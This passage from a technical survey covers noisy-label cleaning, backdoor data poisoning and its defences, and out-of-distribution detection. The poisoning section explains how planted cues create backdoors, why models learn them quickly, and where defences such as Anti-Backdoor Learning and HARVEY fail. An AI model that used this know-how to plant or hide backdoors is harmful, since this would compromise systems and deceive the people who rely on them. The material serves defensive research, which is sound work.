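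Here f₁ and f₂ are the low and high curves, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the shares of examples under each. Suppose the losses are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with 70% under a bell curve centred on 0.2 (standard deviation 0.1) and 30% under one centred on 0.7 (standard deviation 0.15). An example with a loss of 0.4 has a 22% probability of being mislabelled, and one with a loss of 0.5 has a 91% probability. The algorithm finds the curves by alternating between computing these probabilities for every example and using them to refit the curves.

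Arazo and colleagues use the probability, w, to partly relabel each example. The new training target is (1 − w) times the stated label plus w times the network's own prediction. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) usually splits the examples at a probability of 0.5 instead. It keeps the suspect images but replaces their labels with ones that two networks predict together. As in Co-Teaching, each network divides the data for the other.

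Arazo and colleagues preferred beta distributions to bell curves for modeling the losses, because the losses of correct labels pile up near zero and a bell curve fits that poorly. Li and colleagues found that beta distributions were often too flat and failed when the labeling errors depended on the class, so they went back to bell curves.

Neither choice helps if the losses form only one hump. Li and colleagues trained a network for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise that swapped similar classes, such as dogs and cats. The network quickly became confident in the wrong labels too, and most losses ended up near zero, as one would expect from the calculation in which "cat" got a push of +30. The researchers partly fixed this by penalising confident predictions during the first epochs, which spread the losses out again.

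Longer training can merge the humps even when the errors are scattered. Another survey, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), describes a remedy that adds up each example's loss over all the epochs so far. An example the network learned late keeps a high total even after its current loss has fallen.

### Confident learning

Unlike a filter based only on loss, *Confident Learning* (2019) estimates which classes people confuse with which. It does this by counting examples, using predicted probabilities from a model that did not train on the example being predicted. Each class has a threshold, equal to the average probability the model gives that class on examples carrying its label. An example counts as probably belonging to a class if the model's probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches the threshold for more than one class, it counts toward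 the one with the highest probability.

Here is a small case with ten photographs.

| Stated label | Model's probability for the stated label | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Cat | 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.53 |

The last "dog" has a probability of 0.85 for cat, which is above the cat threshold, so the method counts it as a probable cat. The last "cat" has a probability of 0.90 for dog and counts as a probable dog. The fourth "cat" has probabilities of 0.60 for dog and 0.40 for cat, both below the thresholds for those classes, so the method leaves it out of the count.

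| | Probably dog | Probably cat | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "dog" | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Labelled "cat" | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The next step rescales each row to match the number of examples with that label. The "cat" row becomes 1.25 and 3.75, which gives an estimate that 2.25 of the ten labels, or 22.5%, are wrong. A simpler rule that flags every photograph where the model gives another class a higher probability would have flagged the fourth "cat" too. The separate thresholds prevent this because the model is generally more confident about dogs than about cats, so 0.60 for dog falls below the threshold for dogs.

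These counts give candidates for correction. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used confident learning to find suspect labels, which people then reviewed. The review matters because the method depends on the model's probabilities, which can be high on images far from the training data. It also matters because scoring only held-out examples doesn't expose errors they share with the training examples.

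### When small loss is provably right

In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) worked out conditions under which correct labels always have lower losses than wrong ones. They assume that every image has one true class and that labelling errors depend only on this class. Let Tᵢⱼ be the share of images of class i that carry the label j. A network that minimises the expected loss on unlimited noisy data learns exactly these shares, so its loss on an image of class i with label j is −ln Tᵢⱼ.

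The rule then works if each Tᵢᵢ is larger than every other entry in its row and its column. The row condition means that the true label is the most common one for each class, so the network predicts the right class. The column condition means that images of class j are more likely than images of any other class to get the label j, so real cats have the lowest loss among images labelled "cat".

The guarantee covers only images with the same stated label. Suppose that 45% of dogs carry the label "cat", 5% of cats carry the label "dog", and 60% of frogs carry wrong labels spread over the nine other classes. All other labels are correct. Both conditions hold, but the losses look like this:

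| Image | Label | Share of that class with this label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "cat" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Dog | "cat" | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Frog | "frog" | 0.40 | 0.92 |

A filter that ranks all the images together by loss can keep mislabelled dogs and drop correctly labelled frogs. Gui and colleagues therefore rank examples separately for each label, and average the loss over epochs because it fluctuates. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise between similar classes, 95.0% of the labels they selected were correct, compared with 90.6% for Co-Teaching. Averaging the loss without the separate ranking gave 92.0%.

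If 60% of the examples in every class are mislabelled as one neighbouring class, the conditions fail, and wrong labels have a lower loss (−ln 0.6 = 0.51) than correct ones (−ln 0.4 = 0.92). Gui and colleagues saw this pattern in their tests at 50% and 60% noise of this type.

Real networks also don't reach the ideal probabilities. The guarantee still holds if each of the network's probabilities differs from the ideal by less than half the gap between the two relevant entries of T. For labels redrawn at random from all ten classes, this margin shrinks steadily as the noise increases. The table compares the margin with the share of correct labels that Gui and colleagues' method selected on CIFAR-10.

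| Labels redrawn | Labels still correct | Permitted error in each probability | Correct among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 0.45 | 99.1% |
| 30% | 73% | 0.35 | 97.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.25 | 94.7% |
| 70% | 37% | 0.15 | 88.4% |
| 90% | 19% | 0.05 | 46.9% |

At 90% noise, the true label is still the most common one for every class, so a perfect network would separate the right labels from the wrong ones without error. A real network would have to estimate every probability to within 0.05 to do the same, and it mostly can't. The selection was still much better than chance, which would have given 19%.

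More recent guarantees also rest on strong assumptions. *Step-E* (2025) assumes that some threshold separates the losses of clean and corrupted examples, and acknowledges that this is idealised. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) draws many random subsets of the data and, for each example, averages the cross-validation error of the subsets that contain it. Subsets that contain a wrong label have slightly more noise on average, and the paper proves that the noise levels for clean and mislabelled examples follow different distributions, so the midpoint between them can serve as a cutoff. But the method infers noise levels from cross-validation error by assuming a linear relationship, and a shared labelling error that a model can predict may add little to cross-validation error.

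Gui and colleagues left open the case in which errors depend on the image, as they do for the low-contrast dogs mostly labelled "cat". If 10% of dogs are low-contrast, 70% of the low-contrast ones are mislabelled and every other label is correct, then 93% of dogs have the right label, and T easily meets both conditions. The small-loss rule will still favour the wrong labels on the low-contrast photographs, and a table of average error rates for each class can't show this.

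### A benchmark of errors that depend on the image

Islam and colleagues tested this kind of noise. Their benchmark has 90 settings, which cover small photographs, handwritten digits and census records, but they trained the cleaning methods only on CIFAR-10. In each setting they used one kind of degradation, such as blur or random pixel noise, and labelled each image with a classifier picked at random from four. For comparison, they used an existing dataset in which imperfect classifiers had labelled undegraded images.

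In the main comparison, the learner trained on the undegraded images with these labels. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images, averaged over three runs, was as follows:

| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, mild | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Snow, moderate | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| Imperfect classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
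| Low contrast, severe | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Random pixel noise, moderate | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Pixelation, severe | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Glass blur, moderate | 64.6% | 41.2% | 21.4% | 29.9% |

Co-Teaching beat ordinary training when fewer than a fifth of the labels were wrong. When nearly half were wrong, it was slightly better than ordinary training on the labels from imperfect classifiers and about 16 points worse on the labels from degraded images. The results of ordinary training differed much less between these two kinds of noise, although they also got considerably worse as the noise rate rose. The evidence about DivideMix is weaker because it was already 13 points behind ordinary training at 10% noise, so something other than the structure of the errors was probably hurting its performance.

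Islam and colleagues trace the failures to what they call attractor classes. With random pixel noise, the classifiers labelled images of many different things "frog". The share of images with that label rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of them were frogs. In the comparison dataset, the largest increase was 8 points, for "truck". A network trained on so many "frog" labels will learn to predict "frog" often, which lowers the loss on images wrongly labelled "frog". Co-Teaching then keeps those wrong labels and drops correct labels from other classes.

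They also argue that a wrong label can be a reasonable description of a degraded image and so be easy to learn. This may explain why Co-Teaching's accuracy fell to 22.1% when it trained on the low-contrast images themselves. It doesn't explain the result for random pixel noise, where accuracy was nearly the same on the degraded images (44.7%) as on the originals (44.9%). The attractor classes seem a better explanation for that result.

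Images that were already confusing before the degradation didn't cause the failures either. When Islam and colleagues kept only images that all four classifiers had labelled correctly before the degradation, Co-Teaching still reached only 46.4% in the pixel-noise setting, compared with 58.7% for ordinary training. Ranking losses separately for each label, as Gui and colleagues recommend, might reduce the pull of an attractor class, but the benchmark included no such method.

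### Comparing filters that remove different amounts

A cleaning method can also look better than another just because it removes fewer examples. Chen and colleagues studied this with a filter that fits a mixture model to three measurements of each image: how many of its neighbours have a different label, how far it lies from the centre of its cluster, and how badly the network predicted its label during training. They fitted it with two, three or four groups and kept the images in the cleanest group.

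With 5% of CIFAR-10 corrupted, the versions with two, three and four groups ranked suspicious images about equally well. When Chen and colleagues removed the same number of images from the top of each ranking, between 33.5% and 33.6% of the removed images were corrupted in all three cases. Before the numbers were matched, the share was about 33.5% for two groups, 15.0% for three and 13.8% for four, but the two-group version had removed only about 7,350 of the 50,000 images, while the others had removed more than 16,000.

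Most of the apparent improvement from a redesign meant to protect difficult clean images also came from removing fewer images. The redesign used a new measure of difficulty and four groups, and the average number of wrongly removed images fell from 7,389 to 2,289. But the original filter wrongly removed only 2,054 when given a fourth group.

At 40% corruption, the rankings themselves differed. To catch 98% of the corrupted images, the two-group version had to flag 80% of the clean ones, while the four-group version flagged 14%. So an evaluation at only one removal rate could miss a large difference between two filters, or report a difference that mostly reflects where each filter's threshold was set.

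Images in the hardest fifth of their class made up 74% of the clean images that the filter discarded at 10% corruption, but only 12% at 20% and 0.12% at 40%. Rare and difficult examples are therefore most at risk in fairly clean datasets, where there is also the least to gain from filtering. Chen and colleagues tested only random label errors and obvious visual junk, so their results don't show how the rankings would compare on shared errors.

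Filters often check an image's neighbours to avoid relying on one prediction. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) measures how far the network's prediction is from the stated label and also uses the image's nearest neighbours, so that a single misleading prediction has less effect. This should help when the network misclassifies an ordinary dog, but less when the dog is the only hairless one in the collection, because its nearest neighbours may be cats.

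### The shape of learned representations

Wrong labels may also affect how a network arranges images internally. A network turns each image into a list of numbers before it chooses a label, and these lists can be treated as points in space. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured the loops in these clouds of points. They connected all points within a certain distance of each other and gradually increased the distance. As the distance grows, loops of connected points appear and later fill in. Each loop exists over a range of distances, and the total persistence of a cloud is the sum of the widths of these ranges.

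They trained a network on CIFAR-10 after selecting 25% or 50% of the labels for random replacement, with eight runs at each setting. In each run they compared 300 images whose labels had changed with 300 whose labels had not. At epoch 10 they found no difference between the groups. By epoch 50, persistence was higher for the images with changed labels, by a factor of 1.29 at the 25% setting and 1.37 at the 50% setting. The difference remained after they corrected for the overall size of the clouds, but they could no longer detect it when they compared each group with artificial data that had the same average position and spread in each class. The difference may therefore reflect something simpler than loops.

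The loss, by contrast, usually separates the groups best early in training. But persistence revealed errors that the network had not yet learned. At epoch 50, the network predicted the wrong label for only 7–11% of the corrupted images and still predicted the original label for 71–79%. When a network predicts a label other than the stated one, it gives the stated label a probability below 0.5, so the loss is above 0.69. A filter based on loss could therefore probably have found most of these errors too.

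Persistence is also a property of a group of images, and to form the groups, Sun and colleagues had to know which labels were corrupted. They did not build a detector for individual errors. They also warn that filtering data by persistence alone could remove valid examples from underrepresented groups.

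## Deliberately poisoned data

Small-loss selection relies on wrong labels being harder to learn than correct ones. Many attacks on training data reverse this, because they succeed only if the model learns the attacker's examples well.

The best-studied attacks of this kind plant a backdoor. The attacker's examples tie a hidden cue to a chosen output, and a model that trains on them gives that output whenever the cue appears. On other inputs the model behaves almost normally, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor. Researchers therefore report both accuracy on clean test images and the attack success rate, which is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class when the cue is present.

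### Why a backdoor is easy to learn

The earlier calculation of how labels push a network's scores treated 100 dog photographs as nearly identical. Real dog photographs differ in pose, fur and background, so their pushes only partly reinforce one another. In a simple backdoor, the cue looks much the same in every poisoned example and always comes with the same label, so the calculation fits it better. If an untrained network with ten classes receives 100 such examples, the attacker's class gets a push of +90 and every other class gets −10.

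The cue can also be very common. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so an attacker who poisons 10% of the training set puts the cue in as many images as there are in a whole class.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen et al., 2024) measured how well the pushes agree. For each parameter, it divided the squared average of the examples' pushes by their variance. In the attack examined, this ratio was much higher for poisoned examples than for clean ones at every poisoning rate, especially early in training. But when only 0.1% of the images were poisoned, their pushes agreed but were together too weak to dominate training.

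### Isolating and unlearning the backdoor

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. Average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones in all nine cases, and in six the poisoned images' loss was almost zero after two epochs. Stronger attacks produced faster drops. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a cue that is hard to learn would need many more poisoned examples to work.

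Removing whatever the network learns first can miss some poisoned images, because individual ones can have a high loss even when their average loss is low. Some attacks still succeed when only 50 or 100 poisoned images remain. The gap in loss between poisoned and clean images also closes as the network learns the clean ones. After 20 epochs of ordinary training under one attack, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned.

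Anti-Backdoor Learning widens the gap by pushing an example's loss back up during training whenever it drops below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 on the stated label. This keeps clean images from reaching very low losses, but poisoned images still reach them because the network learns them much faster. With this change, all 500 of the lowest-loss images were poisoned, and the method was equally precise on two other image collections.

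This still leaves about 4,500 poisoned images in the training data. When Li and colleagues dropped the 500 they had found and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Relabelling them didn't help either. The method instead uses them to unlearn the backdoor, by training the network to minimise

average loss on the remaining images − average loss on the isolated images.

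Because of the minus sign, training makes the network worse at predicting the attacker's label on the isolated images. Since the other poisoned images contain the same cue, this also weakens the backdoor for them. Unlearning reduced the attack's success rate to 3%.

The defence reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%, though the hardest attack still succeeded 30% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 84.8%, slightly higher than without the defence (83.6%) but lower than after ordinary training on unpoisoned data (89.1%). When Li and colleagues poisoned 70% of the data, two of the four attacks they tried succeeded more than 60% of the time despite the defence.

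The method isolates 1% of the data whether or not anyone has poisoned it. On clean datasets it therefore unlearns correct examples, which lowered accuracy by between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points in the three datasets tested.

### When poisoned examples are not learned first

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) had earlier found the opposite pattern. Early in training, a network was more accurate on clean images than on 250 poisoned ones. Shen and Sanghavi kept the lowest-loss examples and retrained on them, using the same rule for random label errors and for the backdoor. Li and colleagues think this pattern was limited to BadNets, an early, simple type of attack.

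BackdoorBench partly supports this explanation. Wu and colleagues tracked the loss under three attacks at various strengths and poisoning rates, and in most cases it fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. The exceptions involved BadNets, where the loss on poisoned examples sometimes fell more slowly, although the network eventually learned the backdoor well. They suspect that the random alterations commonly applied to training images disrupted the small cue. Li and colleagues had switched these alterations off while isolating poisoned images, which may be why BadNets followed the usual pattern in their tests.

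Another exception is more worrying for a defender. When Wu and colleagues ran Anti-Backdoor Learning against a different attack, all 500 images it isolated were poisoned at 10% poisoning, but all 500 were clean at 5%, so the unlearning step left the backdoor in place. Yet Li and colleagues, using a different network, had reduced the success rate of a version of the same attack from 54% to 0% with only 1% of the data poisoned. The defence evidently depends on details of the training setup, and a learner without labels for the poison gets 500 low-loss images whether or not they are the poisoned ones.

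Starting from a pretrained network can also make the signal less clear. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) found many clean images among those with the lowest loss when only the network's final layers were trained on the poisoned data. The pretrained layers had probably made many clean images easy to classify.

Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) found in *Thought-Transfer* that perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, also failed to separate poisoned from clean text in language models' training data.

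### Learning the backdoor on purpose

Small-loss selection reinforces its own choices, and Co-Teaching uses a second network to weaken this loop. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) presents HARVEY, a defence that uses the loop deliberately by training a model to be as strongly backdoored as possible and then using that model to find the poisoned data.

HARVEY first trains an ordinary network for 20 epochs and takes the half of the data with the lowest loss. If 10% of the data is poisoned and all the poison lands in this half, the half is 20% poisoned. The method then starts a new network, the reference model, and repeats these steps for 20 rounds:

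1. Train the reference model on the current low-loss subset.
2. Raise its loss on the examples that the previous round classed as clean, so that it gets worse at the ordinary task.
3. Recompute the loss on the whole dataset and split it into a suspect part and a clean part.
4. Use the half of the suspect part with the lowest loss as the next subset, adding a few examples of any class that has nearly disappeared.

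The reference model gradually becomes good at recognising the cue and bad at almost everything else. Clean images from the attacker's class can be mistaken for poisoned ones, because a model that nearly always answers "ship" also has a low loss on real ships. To recover them, HARVEY checks the final suspects with the reference model from the first round, which can still recognise some ordinary images, and moves any suspect with a high loss back to the clean set. HARVEY then trains a new network on the clean set alone.

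Zhao and Wressnegger split the data using a loss of C(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the stated label and C is a constant. They set the threshold at C/2, so an example is suspect if p is above 0.5. They report that this loss works better than cross-entropy, but both losses depend only on p and rank the examples identically, so the difference probably comes from the threshold. They set the cross-entropy threshold at 5.0, which makes an example suspect if p is above 0.007. This discarded many clean images and lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9.5 points. A cross-entropy threshold of 0.69, which corresponds to p = 0.5, should give the same split as theirs.

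Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks, mostly at 10% poisoning. The table shows averages for one network on CIFAR-10 and another on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet: attack success | Tiny-ImageNet: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 93.7% | 99.9% | 57.0% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 11.2% | 88.5% | 17.0% | 47.2% |
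| HARVEY | 0.9% | 93.6% | 0.1% | 57.1% |

The 17.0% for Anti-Backdoor Learning on Tiny-ImageNet comes almost entirely from one attack, which succeeded nearly every time. The other five succeeded less than 2% of the time. HARVEY kept every attack below 2% on both datasets, including in tests with a smaller network on CIFAR-10.

It achieved this by removing many clean images as well. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, it removed all 5,000 poisoned images and about 4,000 clean ones, roughly 9% of the clean data. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point compared with no defence, so most of the lost clean images were probably redundant. But average accuracy over the whole test set would hardly change if the network lost the ability to recognise one rare kind of image.

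HARVEY needs no trusted set, but it assumes that the attacker can alter only the data, not the training process, and that the cue is easier to learn than the ordinary task. If most poisoned images had a high loss at the start, the reference model would train mainly on clean images, and the repeated rounds could reinforce that mistake. Like Li and colleagues, Zhao and Wressnegger switch off random image alterations during the search, which should reduce this risk for attacks such as BadNets.

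HARVEY remained fairly effective when the conditions changed. At 20% poisoning, attacks still succeeded less than 2% of the time, but accuracy fell to between 89.6% and 92.1%. An attacker who altered the data specifically to mislead the filter succeeded at most 2.6% of the time. On unpoisoned datasets, HARVEY lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points.

### Which end of the ranking to distrust

Low loss is a reason to trust an example if the corruption consists of independent label errors, but with many backdoors it is a reason for suspicion. Suppose a set of 1,000 examples contains 800 clean ones, 100 with random wrong labels and 100 with a backdoor cue. Early in training, the backdoored examples have the lowest losses and the mislabeled ones have the highest.

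| Rule | Examples kept | Wrong labels among them | Poisoned examples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Drop the 200 with the highest loss | 800 | 0% | 12.5% |
| Drop the 200 with the lowest loss | 800 | 12.5% | 0% |

Each rule removes one kind of corruption completely but leaves the other as a larger share of the remaining data. Dropping 100 examples from each end would remove both, but choosing that rule would require knowing that both were present and roughly how common they were. On clean data, the same rule would discard 200 correct examples.

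*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the wrong rule can give a defender a less clean set than random selection would. The paper tested a rule that treats low loss in the first five epochs as suspicious, using it to extract a small clean set from poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. When the attacker had only changed labels, without adding a cue, 69.0% of the images chosen from the targeted class were clean, compared with 83.3% for random selection. The rule selected mislabeled images because they were hard to learn and so had high loss. Against BadNets, where the rule should have helped, 67.0% were clean, about the same as chance (66.7%).

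Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a learner can't distinguish a backdoor cue from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. For example, antlers make a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to answer "deer", even if the rest of the image shows something else, and the classifier learns this without any poisoned data. Unlike this useful link, a link between a planted cue and "ship" is harmful, but both are consistent patterns that help to predict the labels.

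Every defence therefore has to assume something about how the two differ. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as the change in the model's output, on examples with that feature, when the training set contains one more such example:

strength at k = average output with k + 1 examples − average output with k examples.

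Under this assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues prove guarantees for a detector that flags the examples containing the strongest feature, and an approximate version worked against a range of standard attacks. But natural features can be strong too. The paper's example is a rare dog breed, for which a single extra photograph quickly improves accuracy. If the data contains no backdoor, the strongest feature is a natural one, and a detector that always removes the examples containing it could remove the only photographs of that breed.

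## Confidence on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

Most of the filters so far compare an example's stated label with the model's prediction. When new data has no labels, the model can instead label the examples itself and keep those it is most confident about. This is risky because an ordinary neural network's confidence often doesn't fall as inputs become less like the training data, and good calibration on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee that it will.

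### Why confidence can grow far from the data

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class before it computes probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the favoured one depends only on the gap g between the logits:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

If an input gives a gap of 2 between the two logits, the classifier's confidence is 0.88. If the logits are proportional to the input, multiplying every number in the input by 5 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence above 0.9999, even though the new input may be far from anything in the training data. Training only determined where the boundary between the classes goes, and the new input lies further from that boundary.

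Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in a very common type of network. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs max(0, t), so it is either off or linear. The units together divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

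f(x) = Vx + a.

The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. If we keep scaling an input x by a larger and larger factor α, it must therefore end up in one region and stay there. In that region, the gap between classes k and j is

α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ),

where vₖ is the row of V for class k. The second term is fixed while the first grows with α, so the leading class pulls ahead without limit and its probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical rows in V, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

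Dividing all the logits by a constant is a standard way to correct overconfidence, but the problem returns when the input is scaled up further. If we divide by 10 in the example above, the gap reaches 10 when the input is scaled by 50.

Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and only 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, each of the four networks was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

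Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, become less confident far from their training data. A radial basis function network compares an input with stored training examples, and each example's influence fades with distance. Far from all of them, every logit approaches zero, so a network with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1. Hein and colleagues also proved this, but left open how to get the same guarantee for the networks that people usually train on images.

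### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. To find one, an attacker can compute how each pixel affects the logits, nudge every pixel in the direction that favours a wrong class, and repeat. Each nudge can be small because there are so many of them. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If each number changes by 0.01, and the gap between the "cat" and "dog" logits moves by an average of 0.5 per unit, the gap shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 15. If the "dog" logit was 5 higher before the change, the "cat" logit is now 10 higher, and the classifier is more than 99.99% confident in the wrong answer.

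The attacker's search produces the high confidence. It raises the wrong class's logit relative to the others, and the network computes its confidence from those same logits. Confidence would be low at the decision boundary, but the search can continue past it.

Hein and colleagues adversarially altered CIFAR-10 test images by up to 0.1 per pixel, a fairly large change. The network's average confidence was 0.949 on the original images and 1.000 on the altered ones. It was more confident on a random altered image than on a random original about 97% of the time. A learner that added its most confident predictions to its training data would add the altered images first.

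They reduced this problem by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confidence on them. In the stronger version of the method, they first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible about it. The table shows average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with altered noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.948 |
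| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in other classes) | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |
| Adversarial images | 1.000 | 0.633 |

The new network classified CIFAR-10 slightly better than the old one. Its confidence fell a lot on images that looked nothing like CIFAR-10, but not at all on ordinary photographs from other classes. The old network tended to be more confident on adversarial images than on real ones. The new network's confidence did not separate the two (AUROC 0.51), which was an improvement but would not help a learner choose between them.

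### Do detectors answer the right question?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs unlike those the model was trained on. The simplest detectors flag an input when the model's highest class probability is low. Others flag an input when its features, the numbers a network computes just before the logits, are far from those of the training examples.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that neither approach measures whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Low confidence means that the network's output does not clearly favor one class, and distant features mean that the network represents the input differently from its training data. An input from outside that distribution may produce neither. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs may label an airplane a cat with high confidence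 if the airplane has a property that the network uses to tell cats from dogs.

In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, was then shown dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. A detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

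Low confidence on familiar inputs is also common. Some photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, show objects from several classes. The network divides its probability among them, so its confidence is low even though the images are familiar. Detectors based on logits could barely tell these photographs from images of unknown classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

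Li and colleagues report a similar failure in text. They trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 90% of pairs from two other collections. One of these collections is weak evidence because its pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so the model may have been confident about them because it could classify them correctly.

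Estimating how probable an input is under the training distribution doesn't avoid the problem, because it also leaves out how probable the input is under the unfamiliar distribution. Suppose that familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers −2 and 2 are equally probable under the familiar curve, but the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar one is e^(2x − 2), which is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. Even perfect knowledge of the familiar data isn't enough to calculate this ratio. Choi's language model had the same difficulty with new discoveries and invented falsehoods.

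Li and colleagues estimated how well any feature-based detector could do by training a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult set of unknown classes. A nonlinear classifier might separate some of the remaining images, so the paper's description of this error as irreducible is too strong. Existing detectors did considerably worse than the linear classifier, so they failed to use much of the relevant information in the features.

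Some reported failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that a widely used benchmark counted a class from the training data as unfamiliar. Fixing this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still found the same kind of gap between detectors given only familiar data and those also given unfamiliar examples.

### How detectors depend on the network and its labels

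In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, first released in late 2025, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) tested many detectors on a convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer that they fine-tuned after pretraining on a much larger collection. They sorted the unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups by distance from the training data.

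For ordinary mistakes on familiar images, scores based on class probabilities worked best on both networks. On unfamiliar images, the best score depended on the network. On the convolutional network, the size of the logits was a good signal for images similar to the familiar ones, while distances to boundaries, neighbours and typical class members worked better for less similar images. On the transformer, the most consistent scores used gradients or measured how poorly the features could be reconstructed from a compressed summary.

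Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the features a network has learned matter more than how sophisticated the scoring rule is. Their two networks differed in both architecture and training, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. They also tested only small photographs in at most 200 classes, and the transformer may have seen some of the "unfamiliar" categories during pretraining. Even so, a learner would be unwise to assume that a detector tested on one network will work on another.

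When they tested detectors on unfamiliar images, they left out the familiar images that the network had misclassified. A learner trained on corrupted labels may make many such mistakes. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund examined this case by training 396 classifiers, most of them on noisy labels, and running 20 detectors on each. Even with 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than 5 points on a scale of 100.

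The next table shows the best result that four detectors achieved with any of the CIFAR-10 classifiers. The wrong labels came from human annotators.

| What the detector uses | Correct labels | 9% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.825 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.863 |
| Distance to class averages | 0.961 | 0.879 | 0.867 |
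| Feature correlations at several layers | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.886 |

A more serious weakness, which these figures don't show, is that detectors struggle to tell unfamiliar images from familiar images that the classifier got wrong. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared only these two groups, the highest class probability had a median AUROC of about 0.5, and only four of the 20 detectors reached a median of 0.6. The hard but familiar images that a learner would gain most from therefore look much like images that don't belong in the data to these detectors.

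Random label errors damaged detection more than human errors at the same rate, even though small-loss selection handles random errors fairly well. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that random errors lower the network's confidence everywhere, whereas errors concentrated in certain classes or images leave its confidence high on the rest.

Methods that measure distances between features performed best with noisy labels. Some worked better when they computed class averages from all the noisy training data than from a smaller set with correct labels, presumably because more images made the averages more precise. The feature-correlation method was an exception, and its performance also depended heavily on the architecture. It often did worse than chance on two of the three kinds of network.

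### Outliers, distances and ensembles

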